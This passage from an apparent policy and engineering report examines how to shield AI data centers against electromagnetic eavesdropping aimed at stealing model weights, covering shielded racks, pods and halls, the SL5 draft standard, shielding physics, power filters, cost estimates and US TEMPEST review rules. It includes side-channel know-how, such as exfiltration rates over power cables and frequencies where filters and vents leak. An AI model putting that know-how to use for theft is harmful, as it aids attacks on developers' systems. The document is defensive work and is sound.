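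For a developer guarding its own models, the main advantage of shared enclosures is that 87 of them have far fewer doors to maintain than 700 cabinets. If an enclosure has room for an aisle, a technician can close the door behind him and work while the other racks keep running. Without an aisle, opening the door exposes 576 GPUs, compared with 72 for a single cabinet.

### Shielded halls

A shielded hall has one barrier, which the builder and a testing firm can measure before any servers arrive. Operators can then replace servers and racks without affecting the shield. They need to test it again only after someone adds a pipe or power feed, a wall is damaged or a door seal wears out. People pass through the entrance all day, but two shielded doors that interlock preserve the radio barrier because one is always closed. Many secure sites use interlocking doors to stop intruders from following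 staff in.

This approach is weak because it relies on everyone and everything inside the hall being trustworthy. An employee or visitor can stand a metre from a rack, the distance at which Horvath and colleagues picked up hints of weights from a gaming card. A technician can fix a probe to a circuit board, as the BarraCUDA team did. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, notes that an attacker in a shared data center can walk in and plant a spying device or alter the hardware.

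The shield would stop a planted device from sending its data out by radio, but the device could still store the data until someone carried it out, or send it along a cable that legitimately leaves the hall. Commercial TEMPEST-grade power filters typically let through signals of up to several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that with a bandwidth of 10 kHz and a signal as strong as the noise, each power cable could carry up to 10,000 bits per second. If an attacker had transmitters on all 64 cables of a pod and could receive each signal separately, sending a terabyte of weights would take about five months. This assumes the maximum data rate, and the transmitters would also need access to the weights.

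Other measures are needed against insiders and implants. Operators can require staff to work in pairs, search people on the way out and inspect equipment before installing it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, also recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centers and discourage the purchase of components from China.

### Distance alone

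A developer with enough land can leave the equipment and the building unshielded and rely on the distance to the fence. Replacing the hardware doesn't change that distance, although more powerful hardware may emit stronger signals. An assessor has to measure how much signals weaken before they reach the boundary, and repeat the measurement if the building or the boundary changes.

Distance is a weak substitute for metal shielding, since moving the fence ten times as far away adds only 20 dB of attenuation. It also doesn't stop signals from leaving the site along power lines and pipes, or protect against a vehicle that gets through the gate.

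| Barrier | What it mainly stops | What it misses | Who tests it | When hardware changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified server | Listeners even at close range | Cables between servers, implants added later | A government-approved laboratory | New approval or a new test |
| Shielded rack | Listeners in the hall | Anyone who opens the door, implants inside | A commercial firm | No new test if the cabinet is unchanged |
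| Shielded pod | Listeners elsewhere in the hall | Anyone who enters, implants inside | The operator or an inspector | No new test if the racks fit |
| Shielded hall | Listeners outside the hall | Everyone and everything in the hall | A commercial firm, or government assessors for classified work | Nothing, unless the shield changes |
| Distance | Listeners beyond the fence | Outgoing lines, everyone on the site | An assessor | Usually nothing |

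### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these barriers. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers, data center operators and government specialists. The group wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including buildings, because developers can't add them at short notice.

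The draft divides a developer's facilities into zones. A Red Zone is a hardened area that contains every system with network access to protected models and secrets. Within the network, Weight Enclaves contain the systems that work directly with the weights. For emanations and related risks, the draft requires:

- radio shielding around Red Zones, built in from the start as far as practicable;
- dedicated power conditioning, to prevent anyone from analyzing the power line;
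- wired equipment only, with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones;
- racks that meet NSA 94-106 for Weight Enclave systems that process protected models;
- physically protected cable routes for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone.

The last requirement is stricter than the usual rule for rooms that hold classified intelligence, because that rule applies only to unencrypted traffic. Two authorized people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times, which partly addresses the risk from insiders that shielding does not remove.

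Shielding both the zone and the rack puts two barriers between the weights and a listener outside, so one remains if a technician opens a rack or the zone's shield has a flaw. But it combines the costs and inconvenience of both, and in a Weight Enclave full of GPUs, almost every rack would need a shielded cabinet.

Thiergart and colleagues cite TEMPEST/1-92 as the technical reference for the Red Zone shielding. It is a poor fit because it is a laboratory test for equipment and contains no instructions for shielding a room. Much of it is also secret. The draft's references omit the government's RED/BLACK installation guidance, which covers buildings, cables and power.

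The draft also doesn't specify whether the power conditioning has to hide the slow power swings of a training run, which radio-frequency filters would barely reduce.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list several unsettled physical questions, including which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone should belong to. The answer would determine how weak the equipment's emissions have to be. A single answer may not suit every site, because the draft allows Red Zones to include offices in cities such as San Francisco as well as remote data centers. An office has less land around it and contains the screens.

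They also ask whether the racks need the full attenuation of NSA 94-106 or could meet a reduced specification. The radio attack on an RTX 4090 gives a rough idea of how much is needed. From 100 m away, the attack would take nearly eight months, even on assumptions that favoured the attacker. A rack that weakened the signal by another 40 dB would multiply this time by 10,000, to more than 6,000 years. An antenna array with 16 dB of gain would reduce that to about 160 years.

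So 40 dB would be more than enough against that attack at that distance. The argument for 100 dB depends on threats that are harder to measure, such as the theft of short keys, deliberate transmitters and methods that intelligence agencies keep secret. Researchers would also need measurements from a real data-center rack, since its emissions may be stronger than those of one gaming card.

Another open question is whether Weight Enclaves should have their own racks, rooms or buildings. A separate building would let a developer shield one hall and leave the rest of the site unshielded. The draft also leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share, since a shared pipe or cable can carry signals past a shield.

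Under the draft, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager, rather than the government, would approve the facility. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It could for the shielding's performance, because a commercial firm can measure how many decibels a wall blocks. It is less convincing for deciding how many decibels are enough, because the approver can't see the classified limits and works for the company that pays for the shielding.

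### Standards that say little

Most security standards give data center operators even less guidance. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models for a single owner. It concludes that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified settings.

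A paper from APC Technology Group, which has a commercial interest in the subject, finds much the same in Europe. It reports that under ISO 27001 a risk assessment determines whether protection is needed, that the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive doesn't specifically mention radio shielding, and that guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sets no performance criteria for emissions.

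NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes one for emanations. The control requires organisations to follow national policies according to the security category or classification of their information, which is little help to a company with no classified information. NIST also leaves it out of the high-impact baseline, the set of controls that the Foundation for American Innovation recommends as a starting point. A developer that followed this recommendation would have to add its own protection against emanations. The SL5 draft adds such protection by attaching specific requirements to the NIST control.

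In July 2026, NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, for comment. The draft does not mention TEMPEST or compromising emanations, partly because it covers the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel to a separate project. It does discuss side-channel attacks between tenants who share hardware.

But emanations start in the computing equipment and leave through the building, so they fall on both sides of that division. An operator can either shield the hall or use servers that emit less. If NIST writes separate guidance for the computers and the building, it will have to explain this choice in one of them.

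### Sites designed to change less

Some recent proposals would remove much of the conflict between certification and GPU hardware by changing the hardware less often. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes an AI data center designed to withstand attacks by a nation-state. It has special-purpose equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and as few people on site as possible. It also tolerates delays and interruptions, so a broken server could wait for a scheduled visit. Comer and Young argue that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

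RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. The design also uses mathematical proofs to verify that the most sensitive components behave as intended. RAND claims that developers can build such facilities today with proven technologies, although in 2024 it had judged SL5 out of reach. The two judgments are compatible because the new design involves major trade-offs, including limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

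A site like this would suit TEMPEST certification much better than a commercial cluster. If its servers stay the same for five years, a laboratory has time to test them and the approval remains useful. Fewer repairs also mean that technicians open the shielded doors less often. A developer that trains frontier models could hardly accept the same restrictions, because competitors with newer hardware would overtake it. It could move its finished models to such a site, but the weights would be exposed during training.

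Companies already sell parts for the other approach, in which the barrier stays in place while the hardware inside it changes. MAJR Products (2025), a shielding manufacturer, lists data center architects and designers of secure rooms among its intended customers. Its catalogue shows that the company sees a possible market, but not that anyone has enclosed a rack of current GPUs and measured the result.

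Governments also run classified work on large accelerator clusters. El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 40,000 AMD accelerators and simulates nuclear weapons. It shows that classified computing is done at this scale, but not which kind of barrier to use. Distance may provide some of the protection, since the laboratory has a large guarded site, but this is conjecture.

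## How is a large compute hall shielded, and at what cost?

To shield a compute hall, a builder lines the floor, walls and ceiling with metal and treats every door, vent, pipe and cable that passes through the lining to limit leakage. The metal is cheap, and most of the money goes on joints, openings and power filters. For a hall whose servers draw 100 MW, shielding is roughly estimated to cost 1 to 2.5% of the total capital cost, and a few weeks of delay could cost as much again.

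### Why thin metal is enough at high frequencies

A radio wave that hits a metal sheet drives a current in its surface, and the field from that current cancels most of the wave. The part that enters the metal shrinks by a factor of about 2.7, or 8.7 dB, over each skin depth:

δ = √(ρ / (π × f × μ))

Here δ is the skin depth, ρ the metal's electrical resistivity, f the frequency, and μ the permeability, which measures how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. For copper, ρ is 1.68 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres and μ is the same as for empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre. Copper's skin depth is therefore 8.4 mm at 60 Hz and about 0.002 mm at 1 GHz.

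The table adds mild steel, with an assumed resistivity nine times that of copper. Its assumed permeability is 200 times that of empty space at 60 Hz, but equal to that of empty space at 1 GHz, because the field then changes too fast for steel's magnetization to respond.

| Metal | Frequency | Skin depth | Loss inside a 1 mm sheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copper | 60 Hz | 8.4 mm | 1 dB |
| Steel | 60 Hz | 1.8 mm | 5 dB |
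| Copper | 1 GHz | 0.002 mm | About 4,000 dB |
| Steel | 1 GHz | 0.006 mm | About 1,400 dB |

MIRI gives a similar figure for steel, 0.007 mm at 800 MHz. A loss of a thousand decibels is far too large to measure and means that no detectable signal comes through the sheet itself. At 1 GHz, 0.07 mm of steel, which is thinner than office paper, absorbs 100 dB.

At 60 Hz, absorbing 100 dB would take 2 cm of steel or nearly 10 cm of copper. Metal also reflects waves, which helps a lot against electric fields but very little against slowly changing magnetic fields close to their source, such as those around a power cable. MIRI cites a measurement in which the magnetic field passing through 1 cm of copper hardly varied with frequency below 200 Hz but had disappeared by 100 kHz. It also cites an experiment in which a program sent 40 bits per second out of a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 m away by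 varying the load on a processor.

That is fast enough to send a 256-bit key in about six seconds. But magnetic fields weaken very quickly with distance at close range, so adding a few metres of guarded floor is usually better than adding centimetres of copper.

### Seams and doors

A gap in the metal acts as an antenna, and its length matters much more than its width. Engineers often estimate the shielding of a thin slot of length L at wavelength λ as

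20 log₁₀(λ / 2L) decibels

At 1 GHz, a 15 cm crack in the metal lets the wave straight through, and a 1.5 cm crack limits the shielding to 20 dB. For 100 dB of shielding, a simple crack could be only about a thousandth of a millimetre long, so in practice the metal has to be continuous.

NAVFAC, the US Navy's construction command, publishes model specifications for two ways to join the metal. *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026) covers welded shields for buildings that must survive the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Metal blocks radio waves equally well in both directions, so the shield also keeps signals in. The builder welds together steel sheets 3.4 mm thick, and the finished shield must weaken signals by 100 dB from 14 kHz to 1 GHz. The steel is much thicker than the skin depth requires, partly because welding would warp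 or burn through a thinner sheet.

NAVFAC's *TEMPEST [Demountable] [Transportable] [Modular] Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026) describes the lighter method, which uses panels of thin steel glued to both sides of a plywood or hardboard core. Metal channels clamp the panel edges together, with a screw every 75 to 100 mm. The default requirement is 60 dB of attenuation for radio waves, although a note to designers recommends this construction for 50 dB and a short service life.

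Metal foil behind the plasterboard is lighter still. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, in In Compliance Magazine, reports that the foil partitions shown in the US rules for secure rooms can't meet NSA 94-106, the 100 dB specification, which requires metal on all six sides and better doors and filters. Tempest Inc., a shielding consultancy that would profit from selling more expensive rooms, reports that foil takes almost as much labour as bolted panels, punctures easily, and leaks when the tape on its seams gets old. Even allowing for that interest, the saving from foil in a large hall looks doubtful.

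Neither NAVFAC specification was written for a building this size. The bolted version is for rooms under 50 square metres, and the welded version leaves out the expansion joints that large enclosures need. A steel sheet 100 m long grows by about 12 mm when it warms by 10°C, enough to tear a rigid joint.

A hall 100 m long, 100 m wide and 8 m high has 23,200 square metres of floor, ceiling and walls. Shielding these surfaces with sheets measuring 1.2 by 2.4 m requires about 28 km of seams, and each seam could leak.

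Doors are harder to shield because their seams have to open. In a common design, a metal blade around the edge of the door slides between two rows of springy metal fingers. The fingers bend, wear and collect dirt. NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification requires the door's mechanism to be guaranteed for one year or 50,000 openings. A door used 140 times a day reaches 50,000 openings in about a year.

The raised blade at the threshold also fails US accessibility requirements. NAVFAC allows it only on military sites built exclusively for able-bodied personnel, so a commercial operator would need another design, such as a sliding door that uses compressed air to press against its frame.

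### Vents, coolant pipes and fibre

Air, water and optical fibre can enter through metal tubes that are too narrow for a radio wave to travel along. Below a certain frequency, called the cutoff, the wave doesn't fit across the tube and fades quickly as it goes in. For an air-filled round tube of diameter d, the cutoff frequency is

f_c = 0.586 × c / d

where c is the speed of light. At a lower frequency f, a tube of length L weakens the wave by about

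32 × (L/d) × √(1 − (f/f_c)²) decibels

NAVFAC's pulse specification allows tubes up to 101.6 mm (4 inches) wide, provided they are at least five times as long as they are wide. A tube of the maximum width has a cutoff of 1.73 GHz. At the minimum length, it weakens a 1 GHz signal by 32 × 5 × 0.82, or about 130 dB, which exceeds the specification's 100 dB.

The same tube would protect GPUs poorly. It blocks only about 30 dB around 1.7 GHz, where researchers detected the memory clock of a gaming card. At 2.565 GHz, where the Kraken team picked up hints of weights from a metre away, the signal is above the tube's cutoff and passes through. A developer therefore needs to know up to what frequency a claim of "100 dB" holds. A tube of the same proportions has to be less than 14 mm wide to block 100 dB at 10 GHz, the upper limit of NSA 94-106.

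A shielded air vent is a honeycomb of such tubes, each 3 to 6 mm wide in NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification. If air removed 15% of the heat from a 100 MW hall, fans would have to move about 830 cubic metres a second. At 3 m per second, the air speed for which NAVFAC sets a maximum pressure drop, the vents would cover about 275 square metres of wall. It is simpler to recirculate the air inside the shield and pass its heat to water, so that the only air crossing the wall is fresh air for the staff.

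The hall would then need about 2,400 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. At 3 m per second, that would fill around a hundred 4-inch tubes in each direction. Radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water than in air, which lowers the cutoff of each tube from 1.73 GHz to roughly 190 MHz. Water absorbs gigahertz waves strongly, which offsets some of the lost shielding, but NAVFAC still requires a special design for tubes that contain fluid.

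The TEMPEST specification also requires the pipes to be metal, with electrically continuous joints, so that radio waves cannot enter the water. It puts the usual non-conductive section, at least 15 cm long, just outside the shield.

Optical fibre can cross the shield through a narrow tube without a filter, as long as the cable has no metal strand or sheath. NAVFAC recommends converting telephone and data lines to fibre before they reach the shield, which leaves power cables as the main conductors that have to cross it.

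### Power filters

A power filter contains coils that resist fast changes in current and capacitors that divert those changes to the metal case. Mains power changes slowly enough to pass.

The filter needs bigger parts to start blocking at a lower frequency. Lowering that frequency by a factor of 10 takes a hundredfold increase in the product of the coil's inductance and the capacitor's capacitance. According to MIRI, a filter that doesn't waste much power has to pass everything up to at least ten times the mains frequency. In practice, many filters become fully effective only at 10 kHz or higher. Currie (2023), a director of a company that makes the filters, acknowledges in *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* that stray signals below that point still get through.

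The other difficulty is the current, which is about 120,000 amperes in each phase for a 100 MW three-phase load at 480 volts. The largest filter in *EMP Solutions for Data Centers*, a brochure from the manufacturer ETS-Lindgren, carries 1,200 amperes, so the hall would need 100 sets in parallel, each with one filter for each phase and one for the neutral wire. NAVFAC recommends running filters at half their rated current when they serve loads that distort the mains waveform, as many computer power supplies do. That doubles the number to 200 sets, or 800 filters.

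Currie's company makes larger filters, for up to 4,800 amperes, which would reduce the number to about 50 sets. But NAVFAC treats any filter above 1,000 amperes as non-standard and warns that it may need tests by an independent organisation. Filters that share a load must also carry currents within 5% of the average, or some will overheat.

The filters' capacitors draw current even when the servers are idle. NAVFAC lets this current reach 30% of a filter's rating. For 200 filter sets rated at 1,200 amperes each, the worst case is 72,000 amperes per phase. This current uses little energy, but the cables and transformers have to carry it, and the operator may need extra equipment to cancel it.

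Bringing the power in at 13,800 volts would reduce the current to about 4,200 amperes per phase. The transformers would then have to be inside the shield, and the filters would probably be custom-made, since ETS-Lindgren's range stops at 480 volts. Even ordinary filters have no useful list price. MIRI found that manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order, which made them the hardest item to price in its estimate.

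### Testing the shield and keeping it working

IEEE Standard 299 describes how to test a shielded enclosure at least 2 m across. An engineer sets two antennas a fixed distance apart in the open, sends a signal from one to the other and records its strength. The engineer then repeats the measurement with the shield between them. If the signal is 60 dB weaker, the shield provides 60 dB of attenuation at that spot and frequency. The engineer uses loop antennas to test magnetic fields at low frequencies and other types to test radio waves at high frequencies. Testing concentrates on doors, seams, vents and filters because they are the most likely to leak.

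Before that, the builder can look for faulty seams with a leak detector, which sends a current through the metal on one side while a technician moves a probe along the seams on the other side. At 20 cm a second, checking 28 km of seams once would take about 40 hours.

NAVFAC's TEMPEST specification requires an independent laboratory or consultant to do the acceptance test. The main survey takes place before wall finishes hide the metal, while repairs are still easy. The tester then repeats the measurements at the lowest and highest frequencies after the finishes go on. For a GPU hall, a further test with all the pipes, cables and filters in place would be sensible, because one badly fitted pipe can cause a leak in an otherwise well-shielded room.

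The operator has to keep testing after that. NAVFAC asks for two years' supply of door parts, twice as many spare conductive gaskets as are installed, and 10% spare filters. It expects filters to last at least 15 years. The specification calls for a list of every part that needs regular inspection, and the operator should add to it any hole that a contractor later drills for a new cable.

### MIRI's estimate for a pod

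The pod enclosure that MIRI proposed in May 2026 has the lowest published price for shielding GPU racks. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per pod of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the equipment inside.

The enclosure needs 68 square metres of steel sheet, which weighs about half a tonne and costs $310 to $445 before cutting. MIRI expects power filters, and perhaps the jamming and monitoring electronics, to make up most of the cost. For the low end of its range, MIRI adds up the cost of a filter's main components and doubles the total to allow for assembly and testing. It also assumes that manufacturers produce the parts in volume for data centers around the world, which nobody does today.

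The estimate is useful as a lower limit on price, but it comes from the same three-week study as the untested design, and it doesn't cover guards or inspections. MIRI notes that each destructive inspection of ten racks would use up tens of millions of dollars of hardware. MIRI also suggests equipment for stopping hidden signals in the optical links of a pod used for training. The estimate can't include this equipment, which would cost up to several per cent of the price of the servers.

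The security goal is different too. The design lets a few kilobits per second escape, which is tolerable for model weights but not for encryption keys. It also relies on the owner's fear of getting caught cheating, which does not deter a foreign agency listening from outside the fence.

### What governments and builders have paid

Public prices for rooms with 100 dB of shielding are scarce. One reason may be that, as NAVFAC warns designers, putting a project's location and its shielding requirements in the same document could make that document classified.

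The best government figure comes from the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which helps planners budget for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Planners start with the cost of an ordinary office and add a percentage for each security feature. The addition is 100% of the office cost if a TEMPEST assessment calls for shielding, and 30%, mostly for soundproofing, if it doesn't. Applying the 70% difference to the guidance's example office cost of $252.40 per square foot gives a shielding cost of about $177 per square foot in 2012.

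That figure is an imperfect guide to the cost of shielding a GPU hall. The guidance expired in 2014 and doesn't specify how many decibels of attenuation the price includes. It also covers offices, which have more walls and doors per square metre than a hall but need far less power.

Buildings hardened against electromagnetic pulse (EMP) offer another comparison, since EMP and TEMPEST protection overlap enough that the US Army Corps of Engineers covered them in one manual, *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990). The strictest level in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019) calls for at least 80 dB of shielding up to 10 GHz.

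A new data center protected against electromagnetic pulses costs about 10% more than an unprotected one, according to an industry estimate in Data Center Knowledge's *Provide Cloud Services to the Feds*. The 10% is presumably a share of the cost of the building with its power and cooling, because data center companies usually leave out their customers' servers when they quote construction costs. The extra cost may include surge protection and protected backup power, which a developer worried only about eavesdropping could omit.

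### A 100 MW hall

None of these prices applies directly to a large GPU hall, but together they support a rough estimate. It compares a light specification, with bolted panels that block 50 to 60 dB, and a full one, with welded steel that blocks 100 dB up to 10 GHz. The assumptions are:

- The servers draw 100 MW in 833 racks of 120 kW each.
- Each rack costs $4 million, as in MIRI's estimate, for a total of $3.3 billion.
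- The building, power supply and cooling cost $12 million per megawatt, or $1.2 billion. The whole site therefore costs $4.5 billion.
- The hall has a floor area of 10,000 square metres (107,600 square feet).
- The light shield, including doors and vents, costs USACE's $177 per square foot plus 70% for inflation, or $300. The full shield costs twice as much.
- The hall needs 200 sets of power filters and 20 spare sets, at $40,000 each for the light specification and $100,000 for the full one.
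- Pipe and fibre entries cost $2 million or $5 million.
- Design, testing and repairs add 10% or 15%.

| Item | Light | Full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shield, doors and vents | $32 million | $64 million |
| Power filters | $9 million | $22 million |
| Pipe and fibre entries | $2 million | $5 million |
| Design, testing and repairs | $4 million | $14 million |
| Total | $47 million | $105 million |
| Share of the site's capital cost | 1.0% | 2.3% |

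Only the rack price and the $177 come from published sources. The other figures are guesses, and the filter prices are the least certain. If filters for the full specification cost five times as much, and the hall had to be twice as large, the total would rise to about $280 million, or 6% of the capital cost.

Applying the 10% estimate for pulse protection to the $1.2 billion for the building, power and cooling gives $120 million, close to the $105 million for the full specification. Neither number is precise, but they come from different sources.

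By MIRI's figures, the parts for the hall's 104 pods would cost much less, between $3.6 million and $15.6 million. The pod enclosures need less than a third as much metal as the hall, but about 6,700 power cables need filtering, so MIRI's total depends heavily on the filters being cheap. The total also leaves out the labour of installation and testing, which the USACE figure for a finished building should largely include.

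Shielding looks cheap in this table mainly because GPUs are so expensive. The full specification adds nearly 9% to the cost of the building, power and cooling alone. That increase would matter much more to a company that rents out data centers than to a developer that also buys the racks.

### Delay, servicing and space

The largest cost may come from delay. If $3.3 billion of racks loses its value evenly over four years, the loss is about $69 million a month. A one-month delay after the racks are delivered would therefore cost more than the entire light shield. A developer can avoid some of that loss by ordering the racks later, but this also delays its models.

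Shielding can delay a project in several ways. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), a builder's guide, advises clients to allow time for materials to arrive, for testing, and for repairs if the shield fails. Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle*, from a contractor that builds secure rooms, warns that adding waveguides to a ventilation system after construction has begun can cause major delays or even a complete redesign. Both companies sell this kind of work, but such delays are plausible for a hall that needs hundreds of custom filters.

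Once the hall is running, staff lose time at the interlocking doors. If they make 300 trips a day and lose two minutes on each, they lose ten hours of work a day. At $100 an hour, that costs about $365,000 a year, which is small for a hall of this size.

The shield also takes up floor space. In large buildings, NAVFAC considers it desirable to leave at least a metre between the shield and the outside walls. In a hall 100 m square, that gap uses about 400 square metres, or 4% of the floor, and the filter cabinets take up more space. A new building can be made slightly larger to compensate.

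An existing hall is harder to shield. The builder has to put metal under racks that are already in place, wrap or isolate every structural column, and find every old pipe and cable that crosses the walls. If the work shut a 100 MW hall for three months, the racks would lose over $200 million in value, about twice the price of the full shield. An operator that has already filled a hall would probably do better to enclose one pod at a time, or to shield the next building and move the sensitive work there.

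## How are countermeasures chosen, and does the site matter?

Governments shield only some of the rooms that handle secrets. In the United States, a specialist reviews a facility and recommends the cheapest measure that keeps readable signals inside the area the owner controls, which may be none. The site matters because it determines how close an eavesdropper can get, how long he can stay and who has the right to remove him. Under these rules, ordinary servers may be acceptable on a remote campus in the developer's own country, while a hall in a shared building probably needs a metal enclosure.

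### What the reviewer considers

The governing instruction is CNSSI 7000, issued in 2004 and since amended. AFISRA, a US Air Force intelligence agency, lists it as classified, but a redacted copy of its predecessor, NSTISSC's *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), is public. Under the 1993 version, a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA), who must have at least three years of continuous TEMPEST experience, carries out or approves every review. The CTTA recommends the most cost-effective measure and records its estimated cost, and the agency that runs the facility decides whether to adopt it.

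Whether a facility needs a review depends on the country and the classification of the data. In high-threat countries, even facilities with only unclassified data needed one. In low-threat countries, facilities with top-secret data needed one, as did some with secret data, such as those within 200 m of certain premises connected with a country on a US threat list. In 1995 the NSA drew up a new list of countries known to exploit compromising emanations. The names were poorly censored, and readers recovered some of them, including France, Germany, Israel and Japan, so the NSA did not treat every allied country as safe.

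The CTTA then considers at least six factors:

- **Location:** the country, and any foreign premises nearby.
- **Volume:** how many pages, messages or screens the facility processes at each level of classification.
- **Sensitivity:** how much an adversary would want the information.
- **Perishability:** whether the information will matter for years or only briefly.
- **Physical control:** guards, badges, parking, cleaners and repair workers, and the legal power to remove an eavesdropper.
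- **Equipment:** how much the machines emit, from tests or from typical figures.

A GPU hall would rank high on volume, because it can process the same weights all day for months. Perishability is harder to judge, because weights lose value as better models appear, but a stolen key stays useful for as long as anyone wants the contents of the old files it decrypts.

### How the Air Force carried out a review

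The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) is a 188-page manual that shows how such a review works in practice. AFISRA names a different document as Air Force policy, so the manual may no longer be in force. It gives roughly these steps:

1. The user tells the base's security office before processing any classified information.
2. The office marks the inspectable space on a map.
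3. It looks up the equipment's emission class. Equipment that nobody has tested or rated goes into the worst class.
4. It compares the equipment with the inspectable space in a table, which leads to a list of required and optional measures.
5. It estimates the cost of each measure and drops any that the site doesn't need.
6. The CTTA checks the selection, the user installs the measures, and the office inspects them.

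For the second step, the manual tells the reviewer to think like a spy manager who has several expensive receivers and a trained technician with three to five years' experience, and who must decide where to risk sending him. According to the manual, the manager is extremely unlikely to send the technician onto a military base. Even exposed ground outside a base may count as inspectable space if an eavesdropper there would probably be noticed.

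Like the installation guidance, the table includes a warning of serious hazards for equipment below Level I with less than 20 m of inspectable space. The same warning applies to Level III or untested equipment with 20 to 100 m. Beyond 100 m, untested equipment is acceptable with the listed precautions.

The manual's figures for walls are less convincing. It lists about 4 dB of attenuation for brick or cinder block and about 12 dB for an 8-inch reinforced concrete wall. But it also lists 20 dB for 6 inches of reinforced concrete, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure for the thicker wall. A developer with a billion-dollar building should measure the attenuation rather than rely on these figures.

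In the manual's fifth step, the reviewer looks for a reason not to select each required measure. He can drop a measure without a waiver if he explains why the site doesn't need it. Being willing to take the risk is not a sufficient reason, because the national authorities have already decided how much risk to accept.

### How the US relaxed its domestic rules

During the Cold War, military offices often bought protection without checking whether they needed it. A national procedure for deciding case by case had existed since January 1984, but *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the services had been slow to adopt it. At four Air Force locations, officers required TEMPEST-approved equipment for all classified work without an evaluation. An Army officer complained that another command had tried to keep field units from learning about the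 procedure.

GAO cited an estimate that TEMPEST measures cost the Defense Department hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One contractor had planned to build two shielded enclosures, but after an evaluation it used cheaper measures and saved an estimated $800,000. The lack of evaluations also left some secrets unprotected. An Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems found that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspection.

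In 1991 the CIA's Inspector General called for a review of domestic TEMPEST requirements based on the actual threat. According to the Joint Security Commission's *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* (1994), the outcome suggested that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a weakness that an adversary was very unlikely to exploit. The 1993 instruction followed. The commission, which advised the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, went further by recommending that agencies use TEMPEST measures domestically only in response to specific threat data and with the approval of the department's most senior official.

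The Commission reported that a TEMPEST computer normally cost twice as much as an ordinary one. At one aerospace company, two secret US programs in the same building required protection from each other's emanations, which helped raise the cost of a renovation from $1.5 million to $3 million.

The Commission's evidence about the threat was weaker. It argued that a foreign government would hardly risk such an operation in a place it didn't control, because the attack takes expertise, proximity and a lot of time. That argument is reasonable, but it is about motives. A lack of known cases proves little, since passive interception leaves no trace. Hidden microphones can be found, and the Commission reported that 40 years of routine domestic searches had uncovered few bugs, while the overwhelming majority of technical attacks on US interests took place overseas.

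Some agencies disagreed and kept their domestic measures. They argued that protection deters spies and that better technology would make old weaknesses easier to exploit. The second argument has become stronger since 1994. In the backpack-receiver attack by Xiao and colleagues, for example, software did much of the analysis that once required an expert.

By August 1999, Joint Security Commission II reported that the 1993 instruction had drastically reduced domestic TEMPEST measures for most classified work. The current rules keep this approach:

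- The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical security* section leaves each agency head to decide, on the basis of risk, whether classified information needs TEMPEST measures.
- A defense checklist, in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), applies TEMPEST considerations to all locations outside the continental United States but only to selected ones within it.
- For contractors, a standard clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection against compromising emanations* (2019) requires equipment accredited to the NSA's test standard or another standard named in the contract. The government specifies which equipment this covers.

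The US Navy has partly reversed course. In July 2023 it announced that all its future rooms for classified intelligence must have radio shielding, and that existing rooms must get it when they are renovated, according to Adamo Security, which sells such work and so has an interest in the requirement. The Security Industry Association (2026) reports a broader deadline, set in January 2025, for all such rooms in the United States to meet Intelligence Community Directive 705 by the end of 2028. Under that directive, the CTTA still decides on radio shielding.

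### Three AI sites

The same review can cover a private AI developer, although no rule requires it if the developer does no classified work. Suppose the developer wants to run a 100 MW hall of ordinary, untested servers at one of three sites. The distances are illustrative.

| | Remote campus at home | Shared building in a city | Campus in a foreign country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from hall to boundary | 500 m | 5 m or less | 1,000 m |
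| Nearest neighbours | A farm 3 km away | Other tenants behind the wall | Land the host state can enter freely |
| Power | Utility, up to a substation on the site | Landlord | State utility |
| Fibre | Commercial carriers | Carriers in a shared connection room | Carriers the host state licenses |
| Construction labour | Contractors the developer can vet | Landlord's contractors, mostly before the lease | Local firms and imported workers |

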